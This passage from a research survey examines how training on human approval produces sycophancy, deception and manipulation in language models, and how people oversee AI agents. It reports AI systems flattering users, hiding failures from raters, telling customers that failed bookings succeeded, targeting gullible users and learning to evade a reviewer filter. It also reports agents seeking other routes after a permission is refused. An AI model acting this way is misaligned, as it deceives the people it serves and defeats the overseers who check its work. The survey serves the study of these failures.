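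Sharma and colleagues then analysed comparisons that people had already made between answers. After controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, they found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and optimising against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful. They concluded that human preferences probably contribute to sycophancy.

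These findings left open how often raters reward undeserved agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to place each answer on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. On 299 examples, its judgments of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three human judges 92 percent of the time. They applied it to three sets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF, from paid crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena, from users of a public website; and Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values, from people in five countries.

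| Dataset | Preferred answer is more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 percent of comparisons in the first two datasets and 52 percent in the third. Some of these wins were deserved, since many of the users' claims were valid. But when users made invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, the more agreeable answer's win rate still exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and by 3 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, its loss rate was 2 points higher than its win rate.

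Bhattacharjee and colleagues find that raters' preference for flattery is small and depends on who is rating and what the task asks of them. They conclude that the data do not support the claim that raters generally like flattery. Whether such a small preference is harmless depends on what training does with it.

### From 55 percent to 88 percent

Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure colds, and 55 percent of the time raters prefer an answer that endorses this belief to one that corrects it. In the Bradley-Terry formula, which links scores to choices, the endorsing answer scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Training multiplies the model's odds of endorsing the belief by (0.55/0.45)^(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If β = 0.1, this factor is about 7.4, so a model that endorses the belief half the time before training endorses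 it 88 percent of the time afterward.

| Share of endorsing answers at the start | After training, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 12% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 7% | 36% |

A model that almost never makes the mistake is fairly safe unless optimisation is strong. If raters had instead preferred the correction 55 percent of the time, the same training would have cut the share of endorsing responses from 50 to 12 percent.

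Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version. They use β for the inverse of the penalty weight. With β as the weight itself, their result is

change in the share of endorsing answers = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)].

Here A is 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 otherwise, and r is the answer's score. The RLHF formula multiplies the answer's starting probability by the weight e^(r/β). Cov is the covariance and E is the average, both taken over the answers the starting model gives. The covariance is positive if endorsing answers tend to have larger weights than the others. Since the average weight is always positive, training raises sycophancy exactly when the covariance is positive.

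In the antibiotics example, the correcting answer can have a score of 0, which gives it a weight of 1. The endorsing answer then has a weight of 7.44, and the average weight is 4.22. The covariance is 0.5 × 7.44 − 0.5 × 4.22 = 1.61. Dividing by 4.22 gives 0.38, which is the rise from 50 to 88 percent.

The formula uses weights instead of plain scores because a few very high scores can dominate when optimisation is strong. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while nine in ten endorsing answers score 0 and the tenth, a charming one, scores 3. The endorsing answers average 0.3, compared with 1 for the correcting answers. With β = 2, training reduces the endorsing answers' share from 50 to 45 percent. With stronger optimisation, at β = 0.5, it raises their share to 85 percent, almost all of it from the charming answer. A developer who checked only the average scores would have expected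 their share to fall in both cases.

### Where the raters' preference comes from

Shapira and colleagues also trace the difference in scores back to the raters. If optimisation is weak and the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly, sycophancy rises when the average log-odds of choosing an endorsing answer over a correcting one are positive. This average can be negative even if raters favour the endorsing answer in most comparisons. Suppose they choose it 55 percent of the time in nine out of ten comparisons, but in the tenth it is so absurd that they choose it only 2 percent of the time. The average log-odds are then 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 3.89 = −0.21, so weak optimisation makes the model less sycophantic.

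Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the effect of shared belief is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, because a person whose question is based on a misconception then judges the correction. The large margin for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, fits this conjecture. But HH-RLHF had a slightly larger margin overall, and the datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

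The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. To test whether real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for about 30 to 40 percent of prompts.

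They then used best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, to test whether this difference predicts the effect of optimisation. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic where endorsing answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic where correcting answers had. This supports the mechanism, since the direction of the change depended on the reward. The reward models favoured the correction for most prompts, so we should not expect preference training to make every model more sycophantic.

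### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This can happen even when neither signal is faulty. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 0.3 higher than an endorsement, and user ratings score the endorsement 0.5 higher. If the main reward counts for 80 percent of the total, the correction leads by 0.14, and training with β = 0.1 reduces the endorsement's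 share from 50 percent to 20 percent. If the two signals count equally, the endorsement leads by 0.10, and training raises its share from 50 percent to 73 percent.

Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations it used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, although their concerns were more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. With only these impressions as a reason to hold the update back, OpenAI launched it, which it later called the wrong decision.

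By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

People's judgements therefore helped cause the failure and also revealed it. The ratings that contributed were quick reactions to single answers, often from the person being flattered. The testers spent longer with the model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to block launches based on testers' impressions, even when the numbers look good.

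This is a company's account of its own mistake. It shows that the thumbs-up signal from users was plausibly the deciding factor, but it does not separate that signal's effect from that of the other changes.

### Users who like being flattered

Sycophancy would be easier to correct if users noticed it and gave it lower ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how sycophancy affects users. *Science* published a newer version in March 2026.

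The published study tested 11 leading AI systems. According to Stanford University (2026), they endorsed the user's position 49 percent more often than human respondents did on prompts that asked for general advice or came from Reddit. If people sided with the user in 40 of 100 cases, a rate 49 percent higher would be about 60. When prompts described harmful behaviour, the systems endorsed it 47 percent of the time. In a case reported by The Decoder, a user asked whether it was acceptable to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said the person had done nothing wrong and praised the intention to clean up.

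More than 2,400 people then chatted with sycophantic or non-sycophantic systems. Some discussed prepared dilemmas based on Reddit posts in which readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. A single sycophantic reply made participants less willing to apologise. Yet the Associated Press (2026) reports that people trusted and preferred the systems that justified their convictions, and quotes the study's warning that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement".

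The experiments measured willingness to apologise, which is an intention, so they do not show how many friendships a chatbot damages. But if people prefer the advice that makes them less ready to admit a mistake, a company that trains on their ratings will reward that advice. Those ratings leave out the other person in the quarrel, who might have rated it differently.

### How much comes from preference training?

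Two recent studies tested the usual explanation by measuring sycophancy at successive stages of training. This required open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. The first stage is text prediction, which produces the base model. The second is imitation of good answers, and the third is preference training with DPO or a similar method.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examines three such models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Its three tests measure whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues back, whether it sides with the user's stated opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The table gives the average sycophancy score across the three models.

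| Test | Base model | After imitation | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Siding with opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protecting self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training had little effect, raising the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest later increase, 11.7 points for one model on the opinion test, came from a final stage that based the reward on automatic checks instead of human preferences.

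Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of activity in the models associated with sycophancy, and measured how strongly each training example activated it. Imitation examples and preference training examples activated it about equally in two of the three models, but imitation training used 7 to 43 times as many examples.

These results weaken the claim that human preferences are the main cause, but those preferences may still contribute. Frontier models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the text that the open models learned to imitate. Raters' biases could therefore have entered through that text, even though no raters were involved at that stage. In the preference data of all three models, the preferred answers activated the sycophancy pattern more than the rejected ones, so the raters' bias toward sycophancy was present even where it had little effect.

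Yao and colleagues add that the word covers at least two behaviours. They used multiple-choice questions to study 13 stages of models from five families. Every base model already gave way to some extent to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and did so more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. This behaviour comes from learning to predict text and is often sensible.

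The second behaviour is dropping an answer because the user objects. When the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Released models dropped more than half of the answers they had given with low confidence, and between 6 and 52 percent of those they had given with the highest confidence. This change had already appeared after imitation training. In the one model family where preference training followed a measurable base model, preference training made the model less likely to drop its answer. In another family, the rate of dropped answers rose at every later stage.

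The two studies used different tests, which may explain why their results on base models appear to conflict. Yang and colleagues found that these models often abandon correct answers, but their simulated user escalates to justifications and citations, whereas the user in the other study gives no reason. A model that changes its answer after being given a citation may be treating it as evidence, even if the citation is false.

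Preference training seems to add little sycophancy to these small open models, and sometimes to reduce it. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows a change in either direction. Neither study shows how much human feedback matters in the largest commercial models, because their developers do not release versions from intermediate stages of training.

### Why checks on agreement miss a shared bias

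Developers often check the quality of feedback by measuring how often raters agree, but agreement shows consistency, not accuracy. If each rater independently prefers the endorsing answer about antibiotics 55 percent of the time, two raters agree in 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5 percent, of cases. This is close to the 50 percent expected from coin tosses, so the bias looks like noise. If each rater prefers that answer 90 percent of the time, two raters agree in 82 percent of cases, and the stronger bias makes the data look excellent.

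As with the recipe photographs, more comparisons would only make developers more confident in the wrong ranking. Methods that favour reliable raters could also give less weight to anyone who resisted the flattery.

Such a bias could come from working conditions as well as from taste. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that prolonged stress may change what raters reward. If stress moved most raters in the same direction, the effect would not average out, and the reward model would learn it. Shared conditions may also make raters' errors correlated, so that a large team provides less information than its size suggests. If the errors of any two of 100 raters have a correlation of 0.1, the team's average rating is only about as precise as that of nine independent raters. The paper includes a plan for testing the stress hypothesis, but nobody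 has yet measured the effect in preference data.

To find a bias that raters share, developers need a standard that does not come from those raters. They can include questions with known answers in which the user is wrong, and count how often the raters choose the flattering reply. With 400 such comparisons, a rate of 55 percent would be two standard errors above an even split. This method works for factual questions, such as whether antibiotics cure colds, but it is much less useful for personal judgments, such as whether someone was right to shout at her sister.

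### Corrections

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from raising sycophancy is

λ = max(0, β · ln(m₁/m₀)),

where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of the endorsing and correcting answers. In the antibiotics example, λ = 0.1 × ln 7.44 = 0.20. This cancels the raters' lean exactly and leaves the model at 50 percent. The proof shows that no other policy meets the condition while staying closer to what ordinary training would have produced.

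They have not tested this penalty in a full training run, but they report an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the highest-scoring answers less sycophantic. The penalty also needs a detector that can tell when the user is wrong and when an answer endorses the mistake, and optimisation may find answers that the detector misses. Even with a perfect detector, the penalty would only return the model to its starting level of sycophancy. If imitation had already produced a model that protects users' self-image 78 percent of the time, it would continue to do so at that rate.

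Shapira and colleagues also see their analysis as support for replacing human raters with AI ones, but the written rules that AI raters follow can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values that might lead an AI judge to favour sycophantic answers, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. When they trained a small model with judges told to emphasise these values, inappropriate agreement was 3 percentage points higher than when the judges were told to play them down. The effect is modest, and they had picked these values because they were likely to encourage sycophancy. Values chosen at random moved the results in both directions.

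Developers could also collect different feedback. The small margin in Community Alignment suggests that the choice of raters and instructions matters, though nobody has shown that training on such data makes a model less sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking separately how raters respond to valid and invalid claims, and rebalancing the data before training. Better training data would not cover every situation that arises in use. Across 14 models, placing a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

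Whatever the method, developers have to avoid rewarding stubbornness. Yao and colleagues point out that a model may keep its answer because it is more certain, not because it is better at weighing what the user says, and such a model will also keep its wrong answers. They prefer a model that keeps a firmly held answer when the user objects without giving a reason, gives more weight to a credible source than a discredited one, and changes its answer more readily when it is unsure. No model they tested did all three, but each behavior appeared in at least one.

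## Can training on human approval teach a system to manipulate people?

A sycophantic answer exploits a preference the rater already has. A system can also win approval by changing what she sees, what she believes or what she wants.

In 2017, researchers used human judgements to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping the ball, and the raters approved. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues mention this as an early case of people misreading what they were asked to judge.

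Manipulation can take three forms. Suppose a homeowner pays a builder only if she likes her new fence. He can turn its good side towards the house, so his work looks better than it is. He can tell her that the soft patches in the posts are harmless, which gives her a false belief. Or he can talk her out of caring about fences, which changes what she wants. If she knew the facts, she would withdraw her approval in the first two cases, but she might not in the third, so better information would not protect her there.

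None of the three cases requires a plan to deceive, although the builder does know what he is doing. Some of the hand's early movements happened to look like grasping, raters preferred them, and training made them more likely. The hand did not need to know that anybody was watching. Lang and colleagues use a definition of deception that covers such cases, in which a system deceives people if it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, such as a high score.

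### Raters who see only part of what happened

Suppose an assistant completes a task 70 percent of the time, and the rater sees only its final report. She approves 70 percent of the reports if the assistant includes its failures, and all of them if it leaves its failures out. The success rate is the same in both cases, but training on her approval favours leaving failures out.

Being suspicious of every clean report does not help her. Suppose she scores each report without a failure at 0.8 instead of 1, because some of them may be false. The candid assistant then averages 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the other averages 0.8, because she also marks down honest successes. She would have to know which assistant wrote the report. She could then score a clean report at 1 from the candid assistant and 0.7 from the other, and both would average 0.7. Lang and colleagues find more generally that a perfect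 reasoner who knew exactly how a system behaves would score it correctly on average, even without observing anything, but they call this case unrealistic.

A suspicious rater is more likely to catch an agent hiding something if the hiding leaves evidence. In one example, an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. If the second of two installations fails, the agent can suppress the error messages. A log that doesn't mention the second program could therefore mean that the agent hid a failure or that it never tried to install the program.

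Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, no attempt 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6 because it is harder to repair. The installation works half the time. The rater's score for an empty log depends on how likely she thinks it is that the agent hid a failure.

| What the agent does | True average | Rater's average if she suspects 20% | Rater's average if she suspects 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
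| Installs openly | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs with errors suppressed | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.3 |

An agent learns to hide errors if its rater is trusting and to work openly if the rater is suspicious. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated feedback in their version of this example, the agents switched from one behavior to the other exactly where the researchers had calculated they would.

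Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation. The agent's policy makes people overestimate its results more than the best possible policy would, and it scores higher for that reason. But a rater can also be too suspicious. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message, and the rater tends to read silence as a sign that the agent did nothing. The agent then learns to print long logs that the rater would rather not read. They call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that he worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

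Lang and colleagues prove that, in their model, if RLHF prefers a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons. It also assumes that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, without random noise, and that she compares results by their average value given her beliefs. The result also covers DPO. Lang and colleagues regard their model as optimistic because real raters are less consistent than it assumes.

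### A disputed experiment with real evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. Programming students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments, and they did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

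The question task had two versions, one using a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other using one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward came from passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
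|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case while correctness hardly changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so carelessness does not explain these results. After RLHF, wrong answers came with more coherent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

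Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this work, but found serious flaws in its code. They describe them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a post in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In the question task, the reward models scored each argument without access to the story, so they could reward little except how plausible it sounded. The language model was given only the beginning of the story during training, which was too little to settle the answer in 86 to 88 percent of cases, according to a check with GPT-4o. A model trained this way can learn to argue plausibly but not to answer correctly. The code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

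The critics then reran the question task with the general reward model. Under roughly the original settings, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the paper. They next switched to a newer language model, gave it and the reward model the whole story, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the language model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

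Wen's team replied that it had intended the supervision to be flawed. It argued that people with little time cannot check a long text either, that truncation is common in training software, and that nobody had prompted or explicitly rewarded the models to deceive. This is a fair point about raters, who are often in the position Lang and colleagues describe, but a weaker defence of hiding the story from the model itself, since a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid that. The paper had also presented its method as standard practice without mentioning either restriction.

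The critique also has gaps. It reran only one of the three settings, not the one that produced the rise from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, and it did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Together, the two papers support a narrower claim than the original paper's title. The trained models did mislead real people, but under conditions that left them little else to learn, so the numbers don't reliably show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users.

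### Two users in a hundred

Companies have good reasons to train on users' thumbs-up ratings, which cost nothing, arrive continuously and reflect what customers like. But users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, whereas a chatbot usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its answers. A chatbot trained on users' ratings can therefore learn to treat different users differently.

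Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with an 8-billion-parameter chatbot that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave approving or disapproving feedback. After each round of conversations, the researchers retrained the chatbot on this feedback. The simulated users wanted emotional support, help with a booking that would fail, advice about a risky choice, or a conversation about politics.

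At first, all the users gave exploitable feedback. For example, someone who hoped to hear that a harmful habit was fine rewarded the chatbot for agreeing. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging such habits, telling customers that failed bookings had succeeded, and leaving out the drawbacks of risky choices. These behaviours became more extreme as training continued. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same direction.

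Unsurprisingly, a chatbot trained only by people who reward bad advice gives bad advice. In the more important experiment, the researchers reduced the share of exploitable users in the emotional-support conversations to 2 percent. Background details suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 percent and behaved properly with everyone else.

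A small minority of exploitable users is enough to teach a chatbot manipulation, because it wins more approval by treating them differently. Suppose 2 percent of users are exploitable and approve only of encouragement, while the rest approve only of sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice wins 98 percent approval, one that encourages everyone wins 2 percent, and one that can tell the users apart wins 100 percent. The sensible users' feedback therefore stops the chatbot from treating everyone badly, but it doesn't stop the chatbot from treating exploitable users badly. The details that identify these users need not be obvious, since the result also held when their descriptions did not say they were gullible.

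Targeting also makes the problem hard to find. If 2 percent of users are exploitable, a developer who reads 50 conversations chosen at random has a 36 percent chance of seeing none with an exploitable user. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change even when every user in training was exploitable, and when only 2 percent were, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's.

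When the researchers asked one of these models to write out its reasoning before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. In some of this reasoning, it was willing to deceive people for their own benefit. The reasoning may not have been a plan, because training had rewarded only the replies, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces an answer. Williams and colleagues compare it to motivated reasoning in people, who justify what they are already inclined to do.

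The study used only simulated users, and its authors chose settings where they expected trouble. They admit that the risky-choice setting is unrealistic, because the simulated users who took the risk always enjoyed the result. Their argument requires only that a small group of real people reward bad answers, which is plausible after the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025. How well a chatbot could identify such people in real conversations is unknown.

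### Does the dishonesty spread?

Williams and colleagues looked mainly at behaviour in the settings they had trained on. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, asked whether biased feedback in one setting makes a model dishonest elsewhere. They simulated about 20,000 users who sought help from an AI therapist and rated its replies. Some users were "biased" and wanted support for unhealthy ideas, and the rest were benign. The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter model either to imitate the 10,000 best-rated conversations or to learn from both the best and the worst. Finally, they gave it a separate deception test, which checks whether its answers contradict its own reasoning and what it states under normal conditions.

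| Share of biased users | Deception rate after imitating the best | Deception rate after learning from best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 28.8% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% | 32.2% |

Before training, the rate was 26.9 percent. Hu and colleagues emphasise that it rises noticeably when just 10 percent of users are biased. But the increase is only about three points compared with training on benign users alone, and the rate is lower with 20 percent biased users than with 10. Differences this small may be partly due to chance. The increase is more convincing when at least half of the users are biased, especially when the model learns by imitation. Small groups of biased users had a stronger effect in a second test, which measured honesty under pressure. When 5 percent of users were biased, the score on one set of factual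 questions fell from 48.0 to 41.4 in the model that learned from both good and bad examples.

If the effect is real, this model became somewhat less honest on tasks unrelated to therapy, whereas the chatbot in the 2 percent experiment behaved badly only with particular users. As in the earlier study, language models played all the users.

### Which preferences should judge the system?

A customer who learns that her booking failed can take back her approval, but this correction isn't available when a system has changed what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order a burger. It is unclear which request the assistant should respect.

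Now suppose the assistant's training rewarded Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health pleased her more than reminding her to eat well. She ends up eating badly but feeling content, and she sincerely approves of the assistant, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made her first request.

Carroll and colleagues model this mathematically with a reward function that can change. An action's score also depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system can alter. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy scores highest under every state of mind the person could reach.

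In the simplest case, a man called Bob has a feed that can show him conspiracy theories. He rates being shown them at −100 at first, but seeing them makes him a believer, and he then rates it at +100. If showing him nothing is worth 0, a system that shows him conspiracy theories three times gets a total reward of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The best policy depends on whether the system should go by Bob's original judgement or his judgement as a believer.

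| Who judges | Best policy over three steps | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | Convert him | He was against it at the start |
| Bob as he is at the end | Convert him | The conversion produces its own approval |
| Bob as he was at the start | Leave him alone | If he had started as a believer, the system would keep him one |

Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time come closest to the first row, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Following the last row can cause harm too. A therapy chatbot that held a patient to his original preferences would support whatever unhealthy habits of thought he arrived with, even if he would have come to question them.

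A rule against all influence would also be a mistake. The same numbers could apply to a man who hates running until he has done it for a month and then loves it, and most people would be glad that somebody had pushed him. The two cases are mathematically identical, so telling them apart requires a judgement about which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define alignment for people whose preferences change. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that the best system under it would often do nothing. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it.

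*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is evidence that AI systems can persuade people, but the evidence on whether training on approval leads them to do so without being asked still comes mostly from simulations.

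### Waiting for the outcome

If raters approve of things that only look good, one remedy is to ask them later. A customer who is falsely told that her flight is booked will give a thumbs-up at once, but would give a thumbs-down at the airport. In the example of the assistant that succeeds 70 percent of the time, a rater who always learned the outcome would approve 70 percent of its work whether or not it reported its failures, so it would gain no approval by leaving them out.

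Some failures never come to light, however. Let d be the chance that a hidden failure does. Suppose a report of success scores 1, an admitted failure 0, and a hidden failure that somebody discovers −x. Hiding a failure is then worth

(1 − d) − d · x

on average, compared with 0 for admitting it. Honesty pays only if x is greater than (1 − d)/d. If half of all hidden failures come to light, a penalty of just over 1 is enough. If only one in ten does, the penalty has to exceed 9. Occasional thorough checks can therefore deter concealment, provided that the penalty is large and the checks are reliable.

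In a related test, Wen and colleagues trained additional models directly on whether the answer was correct, which a rater would know if she could wait for the outcome. These models answered correctly more often, and when they were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often. The result comes from the same disputed setup, but it suggests that flaws in the training signal caused much of the problem.

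Feedback given after people act on advice can still come too early to reflect the harm. In the risky-choice conversations, the simulated users gave some of their ratings after they had acted on the advice. Those who took the risk had enjoyed it so far, so their ratings rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and training greatly increased the share who took the risk. The harm from a bad habit may take years to appear, longer than any developer will wait for a rating. Later feedback also doesn't help when the system has changed what the person wants. Alice looks back on her burgers with pleasure, and Bob would thank the system for enlightening him.

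### Judging the steps

Developers can also reward how a system behaves instead of how the user feels about the result. A reviewer who reads the conversation can see that the chatbot endorsed a harmful habit, even if the user was grateful. Williams and colleagues used a second language model as the reviewer, removing conversations it classified as harmful before they could be used for training.

Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to cast doubt on the trip so that the customer lost interest in booking and never found out about the error, which the reviewer was less able to recognise. In the emotional-support conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to give such replies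 from the borderline cases that got through. The reviewer's approval had become part of the training target, so the chatbot learned replies that satisfied both the reviewer and the user.

Adding ordinary safety examples worked no better. Even when they made up 75 percent of the training data, the chatbot's harmful behaviour did not fall by much. Its scores on the standard tests did improve, which could mislead a developer who relied on them.

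Another version of the idea is to reward each step on its own, so that a system gains nothing from effects that appear later. Bob's feed would then gain nothing by converting him, because the first step lowers its reward by 100 and the later gains would not count. Carroll and colleagues consider a shorter horizon useful but imperfect, because it can create other incentives to influence people. In the chatbot experiments, Williams and colleagues optimised over only one or two exchanges and still produced every behaviour they describe. Longer horizons did not make matters much worse, but Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

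Lang and colleagues suggest correcting the reward model instead of the rater. If developers knew what the rater could see and what she assumed about the rest, they could infer her values from her choices. In four small tests where standard RLHF failed, this correction led to the best policy in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. If her feedback contains enough information, small errors in the developers' model of her beliefs cause only small errors in the result. But sometimes the feedback lacks that information. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so her comparisons can't reveal how much she would mind the suppression, however many she makes.

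The easiest remedy is to show raters more of the evidence, as the critics of Wen and colleagues did when they gave the reward model the full text of the story. This helps only if the evidence exists and somebody has time to read it. To catch behaviour that targets particular users, Williams and colleagues recommend that developers also inspect suspicious conversations from the training data, because a general test may contain none of the cues that identify a susceptible user.

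## Do people catch the errors of the systems they oversee?

An overseer who misjudges an action may cause harm at once because the system is already in use, whereas a rater's mistake gives a training run bad data. Many overseers are now ordinary users of AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps by running programs, changing files or sending messages. The person who has to notice that a step is dangerous is often the same person who gave the agent the task and wants it finished.

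When an agent changes the prices in an online shop, the owner can approve each change before the agent makes it, watch the work and interrupt, or review the results afterwards. Each form of oversight requires something different of her.

| | Information | Skill | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | What this change will do, and what came before it | Predicting its effects | A pause before every step | To refuse |
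| Monitoring and interrupting | A live view of the work | Spotting one wrong turn among many right ones | Constant attention, and a reaction faster than the harm | To stop the agent mid-task |
| Reviewing afterwards | A complete, honest record | Tracing a bad result to its cause | A free hour before the damage spreads | To undo changes and refund customers |

Approval comes before the harm, so in principle it is the safest of these checks. But the overseer often can't tell what she is approving. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, with some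 cases involving both.

A request may also be dangerous only in combination with others, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. An agent might ask to copy a customer list into a folder, and an hour later ask to share that folder with a supplier. Each request looks harmless to someone who has forgotten the other.

Even refusing permission may not stop an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, reports that agents look for another route after a refusal because their makers designed them to. Practitioners also described agents that did more than they were asked to while staying within their permissions.

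### What European law requires

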